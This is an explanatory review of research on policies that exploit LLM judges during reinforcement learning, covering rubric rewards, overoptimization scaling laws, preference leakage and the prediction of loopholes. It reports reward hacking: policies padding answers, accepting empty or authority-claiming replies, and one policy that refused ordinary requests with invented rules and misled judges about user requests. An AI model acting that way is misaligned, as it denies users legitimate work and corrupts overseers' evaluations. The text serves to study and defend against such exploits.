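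The instructions for judging without a rubric favor short answers. The judge scores conciseness and relevance, and a long answer can easily lose points on both. The scale for factual correctness counts wrong claims, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate scores lower. The instructions also state that a long list with several errors should score below a short, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it almost guarantees that a policy trained to cover more points will score worse.

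In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the work of Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained the same model on RubricHub's medical questions with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had GPT-5.4 compare the answers using the same instructions. The policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward beat the untrained model in only 3.1% of comparisons. In science it won 38.6%, close to the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their strong judge.

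Ryu and colleagues also tried a second set of judging instructions, from an earlier paper on rubrics, and some results reversed. One policy, trained with a variant of their own reward, won 20.7% of its comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under the new ones. Another went from 14.3% to 65.2%. They didn't report the second test for the ordinary rubric reward because its win rates had already been so low. It is therefore unclear how much of that policy's defeat depended on the original instructions.

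The choice of judge can matter as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on rubric rewards, then had two judges compare them with the untrained model without giving the judges a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained policy. Several judges and training runs therefore support the decline in medicine, while the evidence for science depends heavily on the judge.

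### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

To make the rubric cover conciseness and accuracy, Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%.

Two extra criteria of average weight would make up about 7% of a rubric with 26 others, so a policy can fail both and still earn points from the rest. They are also very strict. If all 16 long answers in a group contain an unnecessary sentence, they all fail, and the criterion gives GRPO no training signal.

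Their own reward, FORK, puts brevity and accuracy on the same footing as coverage. It splits an answer into units of about one sentence and calculates the share that are both necessary and correct, which they call *precision*. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the ordinary rubric score:

reward = 2 × precision × rubric score / (precision + rubric score)

Suppose a 20-sentence answer has a rubric score of 0.6, but only five of its sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.25 and its reward is 0.35. If the policy leaves out ten of the useless sentences, the rubric score stays at 0.6, precision rises to 0.5, and the reward rises to 0.55. The ordinary rubric reward would be 0.6 in both cases.

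| Training reward | Rubric score | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK keeps most of the gain in the rubric score, and the policy usually beats the untrained model. But the reward now includes necessity and correctness, which are close to the conciseness, relevance and factual correctness scored by the judge without the rubric. That judge, GPT-5.4, was still held out because it supplied none of the reward, but the policy had now trained on qualities close to most of its criteria. The 68.0% figure is therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than it would be for a policy that had never trained on those qualities. The FORK policy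 also won 84.8% of comparisons under the second set of instructions, which is somewhat reassuring.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to the weighted sum rather than to omissions. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the points by adding easy items. For example, correctly judging that a patient needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water. In a test on the untrained model's medical answers, naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

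The experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score a four-billion-parameter policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. After training on the rubric reward, the policy's score on criteria specific to each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set, which physicians had agreed on and which was not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Because the same judge scored both sets, whether the policy seemed to improve depended only on the choice of criteria.

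The training criteria were then grouped, with their wording unchanged, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of its criteria. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole checklist raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1, so length alone was not the problem. Changing how the criteria were combined therefore recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss without adding anything to the rubric.

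The rest of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for it. The two causes also reinforce each other, since the sum rewards padding and no criterion penalises it. Other proposals keep the criteria and the sum but vary which criteria are used to score the policy's outputs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, scores each group on a random part of the rubric.

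### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalisation gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

The policy first answers a set of prompts with the rubric in view. The policy then computes how probable each token of those answers is with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone:

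gap = average log-probability with the prompt alone − average log-probability with the rubric in view

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers easier to predict. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, the gap is log(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51. If training raises the 0.3 to 0.4, the gap shrinks to about −0.22, and the policy has become more likely to write such an answer without seeing the rubric.

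This is a useful target because the policy can already follow a rubric it sees. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science with the rubric in view, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 without it. Successful training should carry that behaviour over to ordinary prompts. If the policy instead learns phrases that only fool the training judge, the gap between its ordinary answers and those it writes with the rubric stops closing.

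Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stalled and reversed while the training reward kept rising. The gap was closest to zero at the step where the panel's reward peaked for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before the peak for the 32-billion-parameter policy. This match in timing is stronger evidence than the correlations, which can be high partly because both quantities mostly rise over a small number of checkpoints.

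Stopping at the right step made little difference in these runs. A developer who stopped when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for one who relied on the training reward and trained to the end. The measure would be more useful in a run where quality collapses.

The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out in the two weak-judge runs by having the panel grade those answers, whose scores stayed high throughout. A developer without a panel would have to assume this. Longer answers didn't explain the result either, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

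A greater limitation is that the gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so it can help detect a policy that exploits its judge but not one that exploits what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

### How reliable the panel is

Every exploitation rate above depends on the panel's unanimous rejections being correct. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 score for criteria the experts marked as passed and its F1 score for criteria they marked as failed.

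| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge agrees with the experts about as well as the panel members do, so the panel's advantage in that run is that the policy never trained against the panel's errors. The panel is not fully independent of the reward, however, because OpenAI made both training judges and GPT-5.4.

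Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion did not clearly improve agreement with the experts. The unanimous panel scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 but slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This is consistent with the three judges mostly making the same mistakes. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, about half of the mistakes shared by all nine judges were reports of a contradiction where there was none, so a panel's shared errors can be biased in one direction. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, although this didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

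Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound on what people would find. The unanimity rule leaves out cases in which the policy fools even one panel member. But if all three judges are too strict about a criterion, they count as exploitation a credit that an expert would have allowed, so the true rate could also be lower than the reported one.

The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the prompts and rubrics differed from those in the training runs. The experts' agreement with the panel shows how well the panel grades ordinary answers. The study has no human labels for the long, claim-filled answers that a policy writes after hundreds of training steps, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how well the panel grades those.

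Each configuration also ran only once, a weakness that *Checking the Checkers* points out in several central results on faulty judges. The reported uncertainty covers the choice of evaluation prompts but not the differences between training runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the decline on the physicians' criteria appeared in all three repetitions and at two model sizes, so the result in medicine is unlikely to be due to chance, but the precise exploitation rates have not yet been confirmed in this way.

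## When the judge kept for evaluation is fooled too

The panel in the rubric experiment could expose wrong credits because answers that fooled the training judge often failed to fool the panel, but this isn't guaranteed. If the same answers fool both the training and reference judges, both scores rise, and a failed run looks like a success. Much of the research on this problem uses a design from 2022, in which a model takes the place of human opinion.

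### A model in place of human opinion

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022; published at ICML 2023) measured how far a policy can raise an imperfect reward before quality declines. Human ratings at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so the researchers had a large "gold" reward model compare 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model using 90,000 of these comparisons.

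They applied the imitations in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection the policy doesn't change: it writes n answers, and the imitation picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the imitation's scores train the policy with PPO. For both methods, the researchers plotted the gold model's score against the distance d between the original and the optimised policy, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

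best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. α determines how much gold reward each step away from that policy adds at first, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to compute. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

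| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 16 answers brings most of the benefit. With more than about 150 to pick from, the chosen answers keep scoring higher on the imitation but score lower on average on the gold model. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so the larger ratio doesn't make it safer. When the curves are plotted against the imitation's score instead of distance, the two methods look similar, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

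Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger imitations had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. It peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. More comparison data helped too, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold model.

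### Why the gold reward rises and then falls

Random error in the imitation explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the imitation's score. Suppose the imitation's score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the imitation's score is real and half is noise. But the real half keeps growing, so this kind of noise can't make the gold reward fall.

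Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the imitation was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the imitation will keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Early in training, most of the available improvements are real and raise the scores from both models. Later, the policy reaches answers for which the patterns the imitation learned no longer hold.

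One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small imitation picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, and the imitation's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score dropped to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

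The pothole shows that the gold model is itself a proxy, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also caution that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results from one model imitating another may not carry over to human preferences. They add that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively, so the formulas might fail for policies that can.

The early rise is not guaranteed either. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on school mathematics, using LLM judges that saw no reference answers. Wang could measure real accuracy because each problem has a known answer. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting value. With a three-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the share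 of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%.

When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by about five percentage points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy still showed no clear gain. In the judge-rewarded runs, the judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training mainly made such answers more common. A developer who plans to stop training when performance peaks may therefore find that it never improves enough to justify the training.

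### The same design with LLM judges

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, rebuilt Gao and colleagues' design in March 2026. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 answers scored by gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. They trained policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on 117,000 other prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt.

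They compared two kinds of judge. A *non-reasoning* judge gives a score immediately, and they trained it only on gpt-oss-120b's scores. A *reasoning* judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. They trained it to reproduce both gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and its scores (*distillation*), then trained it further with GRPO. The GRPO stage mainly taught it to finish in the right format, reducing malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

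Training with the non-reasoning judges produced the rise and fall described earlier in the scores gpt-oss-120b gave. With the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges, those scores kept rising on both old and new prompts. By the usual standard, a policy that scores well with both its training judge and a stronger reference judge has improved.

The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about five days on 64 processors, so a shorter experiment could have missed the rapid rise. A sudden jump in scores is a reason to look at the outputs, as it was when Corbitt's policy began producing its single headline.

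### What reading the answers revealed

The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up, and added text vouching for its own response. For example, when a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy refused to write it. gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

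A person who reads such an answer sees at once that the essay is missing. The average scores did not show this. Even a crude count of refusals would have revealed the problem, but someone has to suspect a fault before counting it.

Reading the outputs works so well here because the fault is obvious and appears everywhere. But Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the study doesn't show whether the policies had genuinely improved before the sudden climb, or how people would have rated the peak versions of the policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

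gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the new strategy after the researchers changed the format and wording of its prompt and added rules aimed at that strategy. The judges' prompt had already told them to look for answers designed to win high scores and treat them as very poor, because early trials had produced such answers. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive answers or combining several judges, but they tested neither.

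### What the training judge had learned from the evaluator

Liu and colleagues varied the training judge to find out what made the reasoning judges different. In the table, an agreement of 1 means a judge's scores match gpt-oss-120b's perfectly on ordinary answers.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | rose, then fell |
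| The same, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 0.85 | poor by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 0.86 | poor by the end |
| 8 billion, distilled from short reasoning | 0.80 | poor by the end |
| 8 billion, distilled from medium reasoning | 0.86 | better, but below long reasoning |
| 4 billion, distilled from long reasoning | 0.86 | very high |
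| 8 billion, distilled from long reasoning | 0.89 | very high |

Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't explain the results. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policies trained with it still lost quality according to gpt-oss-120b's scores. The two four-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than 0.01, but only training with the distilled one produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly.

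Reasoning alone doesn't explain them either. The judges in the third and fourth rows learned to reason by trial and error, with a reward for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores, and the policies trained against them could fool only the training judge. When an unmodified Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge, its scores for the policies trained against it also rose quickly, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them rose little.

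The length of the copied reasoning also mattered. The short reasoning averaged 43 tokens, the medium 200 and the long 982. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge reached high training scores sooner but scored lower when gpt-oss-120b judged them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Here, "effective" means that the policies trained with it got high scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the policy they examined most closely earned those scores by deception. Another possible explanation for the result is that a judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning is fooled by the same arguments, so a policy that learns to fool one also learns to fool the other. A judge that has learned only the scores has more weaknesses of its own, and tricks that exploit those don't work on the gold judge.

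The researchers could have separated the two explanations by distilling a judge from a different strong model's reasoning, then using gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the policies trained with that judge. If those policies still scored very highly, good reasoning from any source would be enough. The researchers did not run this test.

The same reasoning changes how to interpret Gao and colleagues' result that larger imitations have a smaller β. A closer imitation reduces the gap between the training reward and the gold reward. If the imitation were perfect, there would be no gap, and the gold reward would keep rising even if people found the answers worse and worse.

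### How an evaluator reaches the reward indirectly

gpt-oss-120b never scored a training rollout, so a list of the models that supplied the reward would not include it. But it taught the training judge, and the training judge's scores shaped the policy. It was therefore not held out.

The non-reasoning judges had also been trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores, yet gpt-oss-120b still detected the decline in the policies trained with them. A shared history between two judges is a reason for suspicion, but how much it matters depends on what one judge has learned from the other.

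Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a related case, in which a model writes the training data and later judges the model trained on it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the "student", on each set of answers, without any reward. The three large models then compared the students' answers to new questions.

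The study measures the bias with a leakage score. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that, so its score is 20%. The researchers calculate the same score for Gemini and its student, then average the two. The table shows the results over two benchmarks.

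| Pair of data writers and judges | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In the first two pairs, the judges clearly favoured their own students. The scores near zero in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had little bias, or that they favoured the same features in both students' answers. The leakage score depends on disagreement between the two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share.

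The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and the smallest students had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up features that recur in every answer, such as format.

They distinguish three ways an evaluator can be related to the model that generated the training data: the two are the same model, they belong to the same family, or one learned from the other's outputs. The third applies to Liu and colleagues' training judges and gpt-oss-120b. A developer can check for it only if the judge's makers disclose what they trained it on, and most don't.

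### A judge that took no part in the training

Leakage from gpt-oss-120b to the training judge doesn't explain everything. The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with its own prompts, where Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. They had not used GPT-4.1 to label data, train a judge or score rollouts for the experiment. GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of answers, whereas the policy had been trained on scores for single answers.

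The benchmark measures how often a model beats a fixed opponent, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts such as programming and mathematics questions. These win rates include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
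| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A policy with eight billion parameters thus appeared to write better than Gemini 2.5. That result is implausible enough to make people read the policy's answers, but a more plausible one might have gone unchecked.

The policy in the second row trained with an eight-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. That judge chose the same answer as gpt-oss-120b 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a pairwise judge that didn't reason. As with single scores, only the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge got worse as measured by gpt-oss-120b. The policy trained with the reasoning judge had learned to mislead the judge about what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 treated the invented requirements as real. Without the correction for style, this policy won 99.2% of its creative writing comparisons and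 97.2% of those on hard prompts. Pairwise comparison may have given the policy another way to gain, since it could now make the competing answer look worse.

OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and may have trained them in similar ways. The policy may therefore have found a weakness that the training judge copied from gpt-oss-120b and that GPT-4.1 shares. Liu and colleagues did not test the deceptive answers on a judge from another company. Arena-Hard-V2 also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but they chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored much lower on the benchmark, so the trick doesn't work equally well for every policy.

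Other evidence suggests that judges from different companies share weaknesses. In the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers adjusted for how often small open-weight models got each question wrong, the correlation between frontier judges' errors barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Training on preferences doesn't seem to be the cause either, since three small judges' errors were slightly less correlated after GRPO. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation between two judges' errors was between 0.16 and 0.60 for every pair.

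Those figures describe ordinary answers, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested answers from a policy trained against a judge. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

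Zhou then gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The last column shows how much more often each judge accepted right answers than wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Difference between right and wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65%, 91% | 31, 6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, 77% | 38, 17 points |
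| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 57% | 27, 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76%, 92% | 21, 5 points |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges must all accept | 44%, 55% | 31, 9 points |

Llama comes from Meta, Gemma from Google, and the Qwen models from Alibaba. The policy had never received a score from Llama or Gemma, but its wrong answers had become more convincing to both. The effect was weaker on Llama than on the training judge, so an outside judge offered some protection. Requiring all three judges to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers.

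These mistakes would also be harder for a human reader to catch than an invented refusal. The wrong answers that passed were on average shorter than before and cleanly laid out, with an arithmetic error that a reader would notice only by working through the problem.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, so the experiment shows a severe case. The gap between the shares of accepted and correct answers can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right can fool the judge less often. When the policy could write out its reasoning, about 84% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points.

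For problems of this kind, Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before considering the policy's. It still accepted 71.9% when told to recompute the solution while judging the policy's answer. A judge that has committed to a number can check whether the policy's number matches, so a wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake.

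An essay has no single correct version to match. Arena-Hard-V2's instructions for hard prompts already tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before reading the others, but the policy trained with the pairwise judge still won 86.2% of those comparisons.

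## Predicting which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit

Before training, developers can run a *static test* on a judge by giving it a fixed set of bad answers and counting how many it accepts. A policy, however, keeps changing what it writes during training. A static test can find weaknesses that the policy never exploits, and it can make weaknesses that the policy later exploits look minor.

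### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of phrases that normally introduce a solution, but the judge kept accepting them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same phrase.

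Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten replies with no content. These replies were a blank space, single punctuation marks and opening phrases.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
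| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

(Agreement is 1 when judge and people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. VerifyBench is a public test of judges.)

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are about equally accurate, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty replies. An accuracy score is weak evidence of how a judge handles kinds of answers that are missing from the test. The answers that Zhao and colleagues used to measure agreement probably included few or no empty replies, because they came from a model attempting the questions.

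Asking for more careful judgment did not reliably help. When the judges reasoned step by step and the verdict was decided by a majority vote of five, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for the empty replies fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B version's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general questions.

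Training the judge was more effective. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, labelled them wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting seven-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies and matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with people. They tested it only on fixed answers and did not train a policy against it.

### Exposure

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a number they call *exposure*:

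exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

The share comes from the policy before reinforcement learning, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers with this pattern in each early training step.

The table compares two patterns from one of the experiments. In one, the answer claims that an advanced method has confirmed it. In the other, the answer claims that it can be proven, but gives no proof.

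| | Claim of authority | Claim of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected number in a step of 256 answers | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The policy was exploiting the claim of authority by step 60, and the claim of proof disappeared from its answers. A static test would point to the claim of proof, because the judge accepts it far more often. But the policy produces the claim of authority so much more often that it receives more than twice as many rewards for that claim.

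### How the experiment separated the two causes

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared each answer with the reference answer. A rule-based checker made the same comparison without affecting the reward, which provided an independent way to identify wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The checker agreed with a manual check on 195 of 200 answers. In the other five cases, it rejected correct answers that lacked the required formatting.

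The study covered 14 patterns known from earlier work, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare verdicts, unsupported claims of correctness and text phrased as an instruction to the judge. An answer counted only if a pattern dominated it and it contained no real mathematical work.

The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the total exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the doses, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

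A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stays the same whichever policy it grades. So if the policy exploits the pattern at a dose of 4.0% but not at 0.3%, the difference must be caused by how often that pattern and the competing patterns occur.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main GRPO runs. In 24 of them, four judges each graded three versions of the policy on hard and on easy problems. Nine more used three other judges, to test whether the predictions carried over, and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

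### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs.

| Measure taken before training | First exploited patterns it identified, of 12 | Ranking score, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The ranking score is the chance that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, so guessing would score 0.5. The false-positive rate scores close to exposure, partly because one of the four judges rejected almost every pattern and no policy exploited that judge. The false-positive rate does much worse at picking which of several patterns accepted by a judge will be exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

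A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Fine-tuning one of the judges raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 13% to 63% for one pattern and from 37% to 61% for another. On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, while only one exploited the original. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues had found the same contrast between these two judges.

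The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs each started from a different policy. Each run had two planted patterns, which together made up between 3% and 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors, frequency or the judge's acceptance rate, and they recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure. In four runs, the judge accepted that pattern less often than the other one. In the remaining two, that pattern was rarer, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

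Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest, so the runs don't show how well exposure predicts which pattern a policy will exploit when the top exposures are close.

Four other runs imitated a repair by adding a rule that rejected one pattern outright. Lyu and colleagues again recorded predictions in advance. Predictions based on exposure were right about the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate were right in none. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, but the policy found another, and the first exploitation was delayed by only 10 and 20 steps. Developers who repair one weakness at a time should therefore expect the policy to exploit another soon.

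### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. All exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread, although the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.92.

The judges were not more lenient on hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the answers with planted patterns in both sets. The difference lies in what GRPO does with an accepted answer. If a judge gives 1 or 0 and accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted answer has the advantage

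advantage = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

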